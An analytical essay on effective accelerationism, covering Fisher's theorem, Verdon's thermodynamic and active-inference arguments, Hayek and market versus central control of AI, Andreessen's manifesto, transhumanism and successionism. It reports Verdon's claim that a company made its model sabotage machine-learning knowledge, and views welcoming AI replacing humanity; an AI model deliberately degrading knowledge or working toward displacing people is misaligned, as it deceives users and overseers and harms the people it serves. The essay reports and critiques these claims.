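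Suppose 100 organisms reproduce by copying themselves. Half have a fitness of 1.0 and half have 1.2, so the mean is 1.1. Each organism is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.01. In the next generation, the first half leaves 50 offspring and the second half leaves 60. The fitter type grows from 50 per cent of the population to about 54.5 per cent, which raises the mean to (50 × 1.0 + 60 × 1.2) / 110, or about 1.109. The rise of about 0.009 equals the variance divided by the old mean, 0.01/1.1. If every organism had started at 1.1, the variance would have been zero and the mean would not have risen.

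The founders are right that selection needs variation, but selection also uses it up. If no new types appear, the fitter type takes over, mean fitness gradually rises to 1.2 and progress stops. The theorem does not cover where new variation comes from. In nature it comes from mutation, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful.

The simple version of the theorem also holds only if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. When organisms reproduce sexually, only the variance from the separate effects of genes added together counts. Fitness must also stay the same while selection acts. Trees in a forest compete for light, and a taller tree does better than its neighbours until they have all grown taller. By then every tree is putting more energy into its trunk and none gets more sun than before, so the average tree is no better off even though selection has worked the whole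 time. And the theorem has nothing to do with what is good for anyone else; it applies equally to antibiotic resistance spreading through bacteria.

Some of this carries over to firms. If customers and investors move from worse firms to better ones, the average improves, and it improves faster when the firms differ more. But firms do not inherit anything exactly. They copy each other, merge, and change their methods when a new boss arrives. A firm can also grow by polluting a river, and selection then favours pollution. The comparison is weaker still for government policies because, as Verdon himself told Hsu, governments face much less selection than companies. He also said that selection among whole countries would be devastating for the people in them.

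In the example above, the less fit organisms harm only themselves. Suppose instead that one of the 100 could kill all the others. More variety would make such an organism more likely to appear, and it might leave no next generation in which the mean could rise. People who fear AI worry about this kind of outcome. Hsu put a mild version of their view to Verdon, saying that they would welcome as much variety as possible, provided that the risk of it going very badly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the great innovations come from the same extreme events.

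Sometimes he is right, since inventors often cannot know beforehand which strange idea is dangerous. But people make the trade all the time. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few volunteers before they sell it to millions, which limits the damage from a bad drug without requiring every company to make the same one. Testing also delays good drugs, so people still have to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety. Fisher's theorem cannot settle that question, because a disaster and a triumph of the same size add equally to variance.

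### From what happens to what people should do

Even if all the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people ought to accelerate. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a conclusion about what people ought to do needs a premise about what is good, as well as facts. As a counterexample to following nature's lead, the LessWrong essay notes that a great many infants died of natural causes before medicine prevented such deaths, and nobody thinks preventing them was wrong.

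Verdon has answered this objection in a thread on X, which a forum user reposted as *For people who don’t want to go to twitter, heres the thread*. He began by saying that one can derive what ought to be, "(what is probable)", from the equations of thermodynamics. This is a pun on "ought", as in "the train ought to be here by now", and he admitted that he was "purposefully misconstruing" the two meanings. His serious argument was that people get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the value systems that survive are the ones that help their followers grow. He concluded that, in the long run, what people think they ought to do will converge on what thermodynamics favours.

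This is plausible as a prediction, up to a point. Religions that encourage large families do tend to spread. But it only predicts which values will be common, and common values can be terrible. If an empire built on slavery had conquered the world, its values would have passed Verdon's test. The test also cannot favour e/acc in advance. If the people who want a pause win over the public and get one, their values will have proved fitter, and by Verdon's reasoning thermodynamics will have favoured them.

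Verdon has a better argument, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". Most people want themselves, their families and their civilisation to survive. Anything that stands still in a changing world eventually loses to something that adapts, so they should keep adapting. This does not break Hume's rule, because the wish to survive supplies the missing premise. In the Hsu interview he gave the example of an asteroid, which a civilisation that kept advancing could deflect, while one that had chosen a technological dark age would be wiped out.

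Put this way, though, the case depends on whether building AI as fast as possible makes people more likely to survive, not on the will of the universe. Neither Crooks's nor England's work helps answer that question. The risk of an asteroid impact is a good reason not to give up technology for ever, but it is a weak argument against a delay of a few years, since impacts large enough to end civilisation are at least many thousands of years apart.

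### If progress is inevitable, why urge it on?

The movement's early texts repeatedly present progress as inevitable. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that its manifesto describes the engine of technocapitalism as one that "cannot be stopped". Verdon told Hsu in 2026 that progress is tied to the direction of time itself and is "inevitable". Yet he also works hard to persuade people to support it, which nobody needs to do for gravity. The LessWrong essay observes that a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people have a choice about progress, nature's preference for it cannot be very strong.

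Verdon has two answers to this. One is that progress is certain only over long periods, with what he calls "fluctuations" on the way, so people can still affect its course. The other is that progress is certain for the world as a whole, but each person can choose whether to take part. He said that some will refuse and others will go ahead and "leave them behind". Neither answer is contradictory, just as a doctor can know that every patient will die some day and still try to affect when and how.

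They do weaken the case for hurrying. If superintelligent machines and cities in space are coming anyway, a pause only delays them. The delay may do great harm to people who are ill now, but that argument rests on human lives and doesn't need thermodynamics. Verdon's greatest fear, a world government that rules through a singleton, is also hard to square with inevitability. If such a regime could stifle progress for good, progress is not inevitable, and if it could not, one of his main reasons for opposing control of AI is much weaker than he suggests. The *Notes* came closer to the truth in describing e/acc as "having faith" in the process of adaptation, since an outcome guaranteed by the second law would not require faith.

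### Verdon's version of 2026

By 2026 Verdon relied less on England's work and more on that of Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist. In Friston's theory, active inference, living things survive by predicting their surroundings and minimizing surprise. They can do this by changing their beliefs to fit the world or by acting on the world to make it fit their beliefs. Verdon argues that everything that lasts must do this, and that a more complicated world requires better predictors, which need more energy. He concludes that intelligence, knowledge and the capture of free energy all come from one drive to persist. He told Hsu that he had begun working with people from Friston's circle and that papers were coming.

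This is an improvement because it starts from survival, which people care about, and drops the claim that more entropy is better in itself. But it uses "free energy" in two senses. Friston's free energy is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's expectations fit what it senses, and organisms are supposed to keep it low. The free energy in petrol and sunlight is a different quantity, and Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much of it as possible. He says that the two are correlated, and perhaps they often are, but the shared name is no evidence for it. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years with no brain and very little energy each.

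Active inference is also an odd basis for criticizing cautious people. Verdon complained that those who fear AI cannot live with uncertainty and want to reduce it. A few minutes later he explained that every living system gets smarter in order to "minimize its expected surprise". By his own theory, then, all living things want to reduce uncertainty. He would answer that a creature that hides learns nothing and dies later, and that exploring is the better way to avoid surprises. It often is, but that depends on whether the explorer is likely to survive what it finds.

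From this theory he concludes that persistence is the measure of how well a civilisation is doing. Utilitarians of the kind he has in mind want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. He regards pleasure and pain as a body's rough estimate of its chances of lasting, since pain warns of death or of failing to pass on one's genes, and he would rather measure persistence directly. When critics asked him why he was trying to maximise suffering, he replied, "What is suffering?", and said that to a physicist it is not even an objective thing. He also thinks that chasing pleasure leads to slot machines, addictive video feeds and people drugged in virtual reality.

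His preferred measure is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. A type I civilisation can use the energy of a planet, type II that of a star and type III that of a galaxy. In Carl Sagan's later version, each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to the score, and humanity, which uses about 20 trillion watts, scores roughly 0.73. Hsu explained the scale's appeal by imagining aliens visiting Earth. Today they would find some apes who had thrown a few objects into orbit, but if they came back and found people using half the energy of the sun, they would be impressed.

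The complaint about slot machines is a good one, and many philosophers outside e/acc agree that a life of drugged contentment is not the best life. But they usually conclude that people should also have knowledge, friendship, freedom or whatever else they want on reflection, none of which is the same as using more energy. Pain also matters as more than a warning. A patient whose operation is perfectly safe still wants an anaesthetic, and a surgeon who withheld it because the pain didn't signal a risk of death would be cruel.

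Verdon compares his critics to the people who denounced Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of things. Galileo was right about where the planets are, which anyone with a telescope could check. But observation cannot show that energy is worth more than happiness. Energy is easier to measure than suffering, but that does not make it a better measure of a civilisation's worth.

Energy use is not even a good measure of what Verdon himself wants. One commenter on the LessWrong essay recalls that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told programmers to think of lines of code as "lines spent" rather than lines produced. Energy is likewise something a civilisation uses up to get what it wants. Verdon hopes that his chips will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If they did, and the world ran the same AI on them as before, its Kardashev score would fall a little although nothing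 of value had been lost. He seems to see this, because near the end of the interview he multiplied total watts by intelligence per watt and called the result, a civilisation's total intelligence, "the ultimate good". One can hold that view, but it is a moral conviction that does not come from the equations of physics.

He also told Hsu of another aim, to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, or how long it holds together. Cautious people could accept this measure more easily than any of his others, and it does not obviously favour speed. If civilisation should last as long as possible, a risk of ending it this century matters far more than reaching the stars a few decades sooner. Someone who shared that goal would have a strong reason to pause if they thought that rushed AI had a one in ten chance of destroying civilisation and that a pause would halve that chance.

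## Why do accelerationists trust markets more than central control of AI?

Many supporters of e/acc are persuaded by a much older case for free markets, applied to AI, and have no interest in thermodynamics. They believe that no central authority could know enough to direct the technology well, that many companies trying different things will discover more than a single plan would, and that whoever has the power to restrict AI will end up controlling it. These are good arguments against letting a government decide which AI products people may build, but they are much weaker against a few rules for the most dangerous systems.

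### What a central authority would have to know

The argument about knowledge comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who explained in 1945 why planners could not run an economy as well as a market does. In his example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers who have never heard of the mine start using less tin. Each of them knows facts that a ministry would struggle to collect, such as which products would still work with a thinner coating. The price lets them act on that knowledge without reporting it to anyone.

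Andreessen (2023) puts this more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*: "All actual information is on the edges", and the centre "knows nothing". The founders of e/acc had already made the point in the language of control engineering in their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that information gets lost as it passes up through layers of officials, who then rely on models that are too simple. These models capture the direct effect of a rule and perhaps the next effect, but not how everyone reacts to everyone else's reactions. Even a state that constantly watched its citizens would have to turn what it saw into something people can understand, and the founders think society is too chaotic for that.

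In *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, a furious reply to Andreessen, Munger (2023) points out that market economies contain a great deal of central direction. He borrows a thought experiment from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian sees mostly green, because nearly everyone is an employee of a firm. This shows that central direction works for some decisions, but it doesn't refute Hayek, because badly run firms, unlike most badly run ministries, can go bankrupt.

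The case against central control therefore depends largely on what the authority needs to know. A regulator would need knowledge scattered among thousands of doctors and nurses to decide how every hospital should use AI. But a few specialists with access to a new model could find out for it whether the model can help someone make a dangerous virus, which prices reveal almost nothing about. Hayek himself accepted rules against specific dangers, and wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on poisonous substances are compatible with a competitive market.

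### Many attempts instead of one plan

Verdon told Hsu that the beauty of free markets is that they have "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". The image comes from computing, where searching for the best solution is like looking for the highest peak in thick fog. A lone walker who always goes uphill will stop at the top of the first hill, but a hundred walkers who start in different places are much more likely to find the highest peak. Computer scientists describe a trade-off between exploration, which means trying new options, and exploitation, which means sticking with the best option found so far. Verdon thinks central control would be "all exploit".

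Trying many approaches at once can make a breakthrough more likely than betting on one. If 100 companies each try a different approach and each has a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A planner who puts everything into a single approach, even one five times as likely to work, has only a 5 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that the companies' attempts are independent, but companies that hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods are less varied than their number suggests.

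Verdon offers his own company, Extropic, as an example. Its chips may not work, he says, but somebody has to try such things because nobody knows what will come next. He also treats the Bay Area as an experiment. San Francisco has the start-up accelerators, which back many odd ideas for the sake of a few huge successes, while Berkeley has the people who want to reduce variance. But he puts Anthropic and, to some extent, OpenAI on the Berkeley side, which weakens his case for San Francisco's approach because few companies have explored AI more successfully.

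The founders would like governments to experiment too. In a footnote to the *Notes*, they imagine many "network states", communities that form online and set their own rules. They take the idea from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. These states would compete for members and money, and the badly governed ones would lose both. This would be gentler than competition between existing countries, because people could leave. However, this arrangement would not help if one small state built something that harmed all the others.

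### Who would hold the power

Verdon seems to care most about the argument that central control concentrates power. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capability, because a company or country with far better AI than everyone else could predict other people's actions and dominate them. Restrictions could create such a gap. If a government bans powerful AI for the public but keeps some for its own use, or licenses two or three companies to build it, people without the AI have no means of resisting those who have it. If each country did this, he adds, their rival systems could end up fighting large wars.

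He also thinks that concentrated power attracts the wrong people, even if the people who first gather it mean well. He called Dario Amodei of Anthropic a good person who may not realise that someone dishonest could take over his company. The founders describe this as a problem of fault tolerance. If one node controls a network, anyone who corrupts that node controls everything, whereas a network with many centres can lose one and keep working.

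His evidence was a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, then only days old. By his account, Anthropic had lost control of its model, which ended up being used for warfare against the company's wishes and unavailable to its other customers. He said none of this would have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos. If his account is right, it illustrates well how little a company's principles may count once a government wants what it has built. But Anthropic had gained its lead in a competitive market, with no ban holding its rivals back.

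Markets can concentrate power without help from regulators. Training a leading model costs a huge amount, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost more thinly and afford a better model next time. Economists have long recognised that industries with high fixed costs tend towards a few large firms, although Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* notes that a few companies in rich countries already capture the value from AI's supply chains.

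Verdon accepts part of this, and told Hsu that he wants Elon Musk to have competitors because there can't be just one player. His fear of concentrated power is reasonable, but it could support competition law, which governments enforce, or strict limits on governments' own use of AI just as well as it supports a policy of no rules.

### Open models and a right to own the hardware

Verdon's main remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, chiefly through open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. No company can then cut off a user or quietly change the model's answers. He urges people who want a good future to contribute to open source or join smaller laboratories, though he admits that open source is "not perfect".

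He wants everyone to eventually own a personal AI that keeps learning from its owner and acts as "an extension of themselves". The alternative, he says, is a few "Borg-like minds" controlled by committees, which could steer what people believe. He accused Anthropic of already doing something like this by making its model Fable sabotage knowledge about machine learning.

To protect this future, he proposed two additions to American constitutional law. One would extend the First Amendment's protection of free speech to "synthetic speech", meaning what AI systems produce. The other would create a right to computing power, modeled on the Second Amendment right to bear arms. He thinks the gap in computing power between citizens and institutions should be smaller, though he does not think everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement.

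Neither amendment would do quite what he wants. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so extending it would not protect users from Anthropic. It might even protect Anthropic's choices about what Fable tells people. Under the Second Amendment, American courts allow bans on some especially dangerous weapons, and a right to own a powerful home computer could likewise coexist with a limit on the largest data centres. Home computers are also far too weak to train a leading model, so their owners would depend on a large company to publish its weights, and the company could stop at any time.

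A more serious drawback of wide distribution is that it spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. More attempts also raise the chance of an accident, just as they raise the chance of a success. If each of 100 organisations has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, the chance that at least one does is again 63 per cent.

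Verdon argues that the way to counter bad uses of AI is to give defenders better AI, which John Greer summed up in the Hsu interview as "A good guy with a good AI". This is plausible in computer security, where a defender can use AI to find a flaw, fix it once and send the fix to millions of machines. It is much less plausible in biology, because a new virus could spread around the world while people were still testing and manufacturing a vaccine, even if an AI had designed the vaccine in an afternoon. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defensive technology to come first, a programme he calls d/acc. He and Verdon argued about open source and concentrated power in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026).

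### What Andreessen's manifesto claims

The manifesto, which Andreessen posted on his venture capital firm's website on 16 October 2023, defends markets on broader grounds than Verdon does. It holds that everything good comes from growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. It argues that only technology can drive growth for ever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits. It considers markets the best way to organise technology because people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. Since love "doesn't scale" and force has failed, it concludes that money is the only motive left to rely on.

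He argues that when competition pushes prices down, everyone who buys things gets the equivalent of a pay rise. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". He doesn't oppose all public spending, and says markets produce the wealth that pays for basic research, defence and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

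He thinks the world could easily hold 50 billion people, and he wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply the total by a thousand. Even for today's population, that would come to about 80,000 trillion watts, roughly two-thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would end up as heat. Nuclear power would avoid the carbon emissions, as he says, but unless people used most of the energy in space, the heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

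The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen describes as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". They include socialism, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and cartels, as one would expect from an admirer of Hayek. Others are terms used by people who try to make technology safer, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially critical of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, and blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power. Despite saying that his enemies are not people, he also criticizes those who hold these ideas, saying that they suffer from resentment and need help to escape.

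Andreessen's manifesto has little about rules, even though it is about how society should handle technology. It mentions regulation only in the phrase "regulatory capture", which means companies bending a regulator to their own purposes. That does happen, but the manifesto doesn't mention any regulation that has worked.

Marc Andreessen insists that he is not a utopian and that his philosophy is not political. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, the political scientist Farrell (2023) counts 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and calls it the creed of a religion of progress. His title turns Hayek's own words against Hayek's admirers, since Hayek used "the religion of the engineers" for a nineteenth-century faith in planning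 by experts. Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* that Silicon Valley now worships markets and AI in place of the state. The criticism is fair, because Hayek's case for markets rested on how little anybody can know, whereas Andreessen is certain how the future will turn out.

### What prices leave out

Jabberwocking's *Progress is good* quotes Farrell, who says the creed teaches that "profits and progress point in exactly the same direction". They often do, but a price reflects what something is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller, and leaves out harm to anyone else. For decades oil companies sold leaded petrol. Drivers got smoother engines and the companies made money, while children who had no part in the sale breathed in the lead. Economists call such harms externalities, and most defenders of free markets accept that they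 can justify a tax or a rule.

This objection stands despite Nordhaus's 2 per cent figure, which describes how inventors and their customers divide the gains from new technology and excludes harm to third parties. The figure is also an average over many inventions, so it cannot show that any particular one does more good than harm. Citation Needed lists harms that the technology industry's habit of building first has already caused others, including online radicalisation and the spread of surveillance into daily life.

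With AI, the gap between private and public risk could be very large. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it will release the model early if it cares only about profit.

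Competition makes this worse when safety takes time. If two companies each need three months to test a new model, both might prefer that everyone tested, but either can win customers by skipping the tests while the other does them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that the incentives behind AI (competition, profit and speed) are misaligned with safety. It goes too far in calling e/acc's trust in markets blind, since the arguments about knowledge and experiment are serious. Customers also punish some kinds of carelessness without the state's help. A company whose AI keeps deleting its users' files will soon lose users. But this works best when the harm is quick and obvious and falls on the person who is paying.

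### Keeping the successes and avoiding the disasters

Accelerationists and cautious people would disagree much less if society could keep nearly all of the market's variety and remove only the catastrophes. When Hsu suggested this trade, Verdon called it impossible because great innovations are extreme events too. He said a society that suppressed all extreme events would become too rigid to adapt and would break down when the world changed.

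He supported this with two examples from investment, but both undermine his argument. One was San Francisco's start-ups. If a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, and 99 fail while one returns $300 million, the fund has tripled its money. It can afford the 99 failures because the law limits its loss on each to the original million. Under limited liability, shareholders do not have to pay a failed company's debts. Investors would back far fewer strange ideas if they could lose their homes when a company failed, so the variety in venture capital depends on protecting them from the worst outcomes.

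His other example was the stock market, where people who keep their money out stay safe but never get richer, while those who take "calculated risks" see their wealth compound. But it compounds only if they never lose everything. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of tripling the stake and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all multiplies the stake by 2.7 on average, yet someone who bets everything they own 20 times in a row has only a 12 per cent chance of having anything left. Sensible investors avoid this by never betting everything at once, but humanity cannot spread its risks in the same way while it all lives on one planet.

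Verdon is right that the best and worst outcomes sometimes come from the same ability. A model that understands proteins well enough to design a new drug may also be able to design a poison, and a filter that blocks the poison will block some honest research. Reducing the risk of disaster therefore nearly always gives up some benefit. But his answer only works if the lost benefit is always about as large as the reduction in risk, and that is false. A company can guard its weights against theft, or give the unfiltered model only to laboratories it has checked, and most useful discoveries will go ahead as before. A society that can't stop a dangerous project also isn't very adaptable. His reply is a good warning against officials who try to judge ideas in advance, but it fails as a general objection to limiting catastrophic risk.

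### A single number from the top

Verdon's own theory allows such limits. In the Hsu interview, he conceded that some central control may be necessary, and he explained to Greer that few bits of information can reach the top of a hierarchy, so only a few bits of control should come back down. He gave the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. A cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model would also be a single number, and would not require officials to judge anybody's product. Some proposals for a pause would not meet his standard because they would restrict research too. He did not say which rule would meet it, and he would still rather have no regulation until people understand the technology.

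Waiting also has risks. Munger compares AI with social media, which was optional at first but later became something everyone had to use. He thinks banning social media now would itself be an intolerably sudden change. He argues that people who want to be free to refuse AI in ten years need to act together now. He proposes a modest law against chatbots that call themselves "I".

Early rules can easily be bad, and they are hard to remove once companies have adapted to them. But governments have often had to regulate machines that nobody fully understood. The United States Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after a series of boiler explosions and more than a decade before physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics. The 1838 act did little good, and Congress passed a stricter one in 1852.

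## Is effective accelerationism a form of transhumanism?

The founders of e/acc contrasted their movement with transhumanism, which they saw as attached to biology. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they called an exclusive focus on transhumanism "awfully anthropocentric" and predicted that people would one day see it as they now see the belief that the sun circles the Earth. Yet Verdon named his company Extropic, borrowing a word that a group of transhumanists had popularised three decades earlier. Truthdig also quotes him calling work on human-machine collaboration and augmentation the "transhumanist path forward".

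The contrast in the *Notes* is largely mistaken, because many transhumanists never had any allegiance to biology either. They had already described most of what e/acc hopes for, including minds that run on machines and spread through space. One real difference is that transhumanists usually want people themselves to become something better, whereas the founders of e/acc would be content with better beings that had never been people.

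### What transhumanists had already said

Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used the word "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, for a system's intelligence, order, energy and capacity to grow. In 1990 More defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek the "acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form" through science and technology, guided by values that promote life. Without the part about values, this definition would also fit e/acc.

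More set out the movement's beliefs in his Extropian Principles, which he revised several times. An early version listed five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last is Hayek's term for order that nobody plans, as in a market. Extropians wanted no fixed limit on how long people live, how well they think or how far they travel, and they expected free individuals rather than governments to achieve this.

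In 2004 More added the proactionary principle as a reply to the precautionary principle, which Andreessen later attacked. Truthdig summarises More's principle as a duty to consider all the harm that might follow from *not* creating a technology, and Torres thinks Andreessen was drawing on it when he called slowing AI a form of murder. But the principle is milder than that, since More asked people to weigh the harms of a restriction against those of the technology, and to restrict only what is likely to do serious harm. Someone who thought AI had a one in five chance of killing everybody could apply the principle and support a limit. More also wanted known dangers to take priority over hypothetical ones, though, which counts against limits on AI while the catastrophe remains a prediction.

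Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was less concerned with preserving humans. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described an operation in which a robot surgeon moves a conscious patient's mind into a computer, one thin layer of brain at a time. The surgeon measures a layer and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient switches back and forth between the two to check that nothing feels different, and the surgeon then removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on the computer. Most of the machines Moravec imagined, however, had never been human. He regarded them as humanity's children, who would work for humans for a while and then go their own way, and he thought little would be lost as humans faded out.

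The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects the singularity, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, in 2045. Sarah Bakewell's *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"* quotes his description of the stage after that, when "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological) spreads through the universe". Kurzweil deliberately calls this intelligence "human" because he thinks people will merge with their machines and that the civilisation they form will still be human, having grown out of the present one.

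### Where e/acc agrees with them, and where it doesn't

The *Notes* do not mention longer human lives, which would be a strange omission for most transhumanists. Max More, for example, spent about a decade running Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Verdon told Hsu in 2026 that he was "for longevity", and that AI might help steer human genetics towards much longer life and higher intelligence. But he doubts that people should want immortality, arguing that if it were "evolutionarily optimal", "then we would be immortal".

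That is a bad argument, and an odd one for an engineer. Natural selection favours genes that spread, whether or not they benefit their carriers, and it has little effect on what happens to a body after its owner has finished having children. The same reasoning would count against wearing spectacles. More took the opposite view in *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), in which he thanked nature for its work and announced that humans would now amend it, beginning with ageing and death. Verdon's second reason is that the world should keep changing and nobody should run on the same hardware for ever. This is more sensible, but uploading would satisfy it without anyone having to die.

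E/acc and the extropians agree more on market policy than on the reasons for it. Max More argued that adults should be free to change their own bodies and minds. The founders of e/acc value individual freedom mainly because it gives the market the variety it needs. Transhumanists need not hold either view. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, wants democratic governments to regulate enhancement and make it available to everyone.

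The founders' claim about biology does not hold up. Torres quotes two philosophers of existential risk whose work accelerationists oppose. Toby Ord has written that keeping humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy", and Nick Bostrom that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Truthdig concludes that most transhumanists are as willing as Verdon to see beings of metal and silicon replace biological ones. "Most" may be too strong, since many transhumanists mainly want to stay healthy, but the description certainly fits Moravec and Kurzweil.

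Effective accelerationism and transhumanism differ mainly over the place of humans. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Bostrom's essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", in which he asks readers to imagine that they have just celebrated their 170th birthday, feel stronger than ever and have invented new forms of art. The "I" in the title is important because Bostrom's posthuman is a reader who has gone on living.

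Suppose there are two possible futures. In the first, everyone now alive gradually turns into a vast machine mind. In the second, everyone dies comfortably and without children, while engineers build equally good minds from scratch. Bostrom, More and Kurzweil all have a reason to prefer the first. The *Notes* give no such reason, because both futures contain the same amount of intelligence and capture the same amount of energy. Moravec offered people the first future but was content with the second, which makes him the closest of the four to e/acc.

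Bakewell, who is a humanist, calls transhumanism and posthumanism opposites that "meet at the extremes", because both treat present-day humanity as something to leave behind. She uses posthumanism mainly for the view that the world would be better with humans humbled or gone, which is much gloomier than Verdon's view. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such ideas, Ćirković (2026) calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Wanting people to outgrow their limits is very different from wanting people gone, but the two can have the same outcome if enhanced people cannot keep up with the machines.

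### Three hopes under one name

People who use the e/acc label want at least three different things. Some want to live longer and become more intelligent. Giulio Prisco, who wrote the Turing Church essay welcoming e/acc, is one of them, and he hopes for mind uploading. Truthdig quotes him as seeing e/acc as a new instance of the spirit behind extropy, futurism and cosmism, a form of transhumanism whose followers want to spread through space and redesign whole galaxies. Verdon also fits this group when he talks about using AI to improve human genes.

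Others want minds of any kind to spread, even if humans decline. The *Notes* take this position, saying that intelligence will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars and that staying anchored to the human form is "overly restrictive". An e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", according to a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

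Andreessen belongs to a third group, which wants technology to serve people much as they are. He writes in his manifesto that people are and always will be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and he mostly promises cheaper goods, more energy and better tools. He lists Kurzweil among his patron saints and has no objection to people changing themselves. But his expectation that humans will always be in charge is incompatible with wanting AI to inherit the world. His views and those on that website seem to have little in common apart from policy.

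Verdon holds the first two views at once. He told Hsu that people could change their biology quickly with help from machines, or merge with them through wearable devices and implants, and said that a person with a smartphone is already a hybrid of sorts. He also expects purely synthetic minds, which might run on computers orbiting the sun. He would like the interests of people and machines to be aligned "in both directions", so that people learn to care about the survival of machines as well as the reverse. These views are consistent as a prediction, because several kinds of mind could exist together, but as a set of goals they leave out what to do when those minds conflict, for instance if the machines need the land or sunlight that people are using.

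### The search for a worthy successor

Successionism is easier to define than e/acc, because its supporters openly say it would be good for AI to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise them. His aim is a "worthy successor", a machine intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them they could either tie their moral hopes to human chromosomes forever or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens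 to carry it. He thought people should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have experiences better than any a human could imagine.

The guests did not all agree with him. At drinks afterwards, a biologist told Vox's reporter that he wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of humans would make it through. A researcher from a large AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because the systems had learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

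The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people hold this belief, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". That seems a better description than Vox's "not a fringe view", because a few people can matter a great deal if they are building the systems. The evidence for Vox's claim is thin, since Faggella chose the guests. When one of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

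Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person said to hold the view. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page reportedly accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to digital life just because they are human. Musk is said to have answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. These accounts come from Musk's side of the quarrel and from a friend of both men, so Page might describe his position differently.

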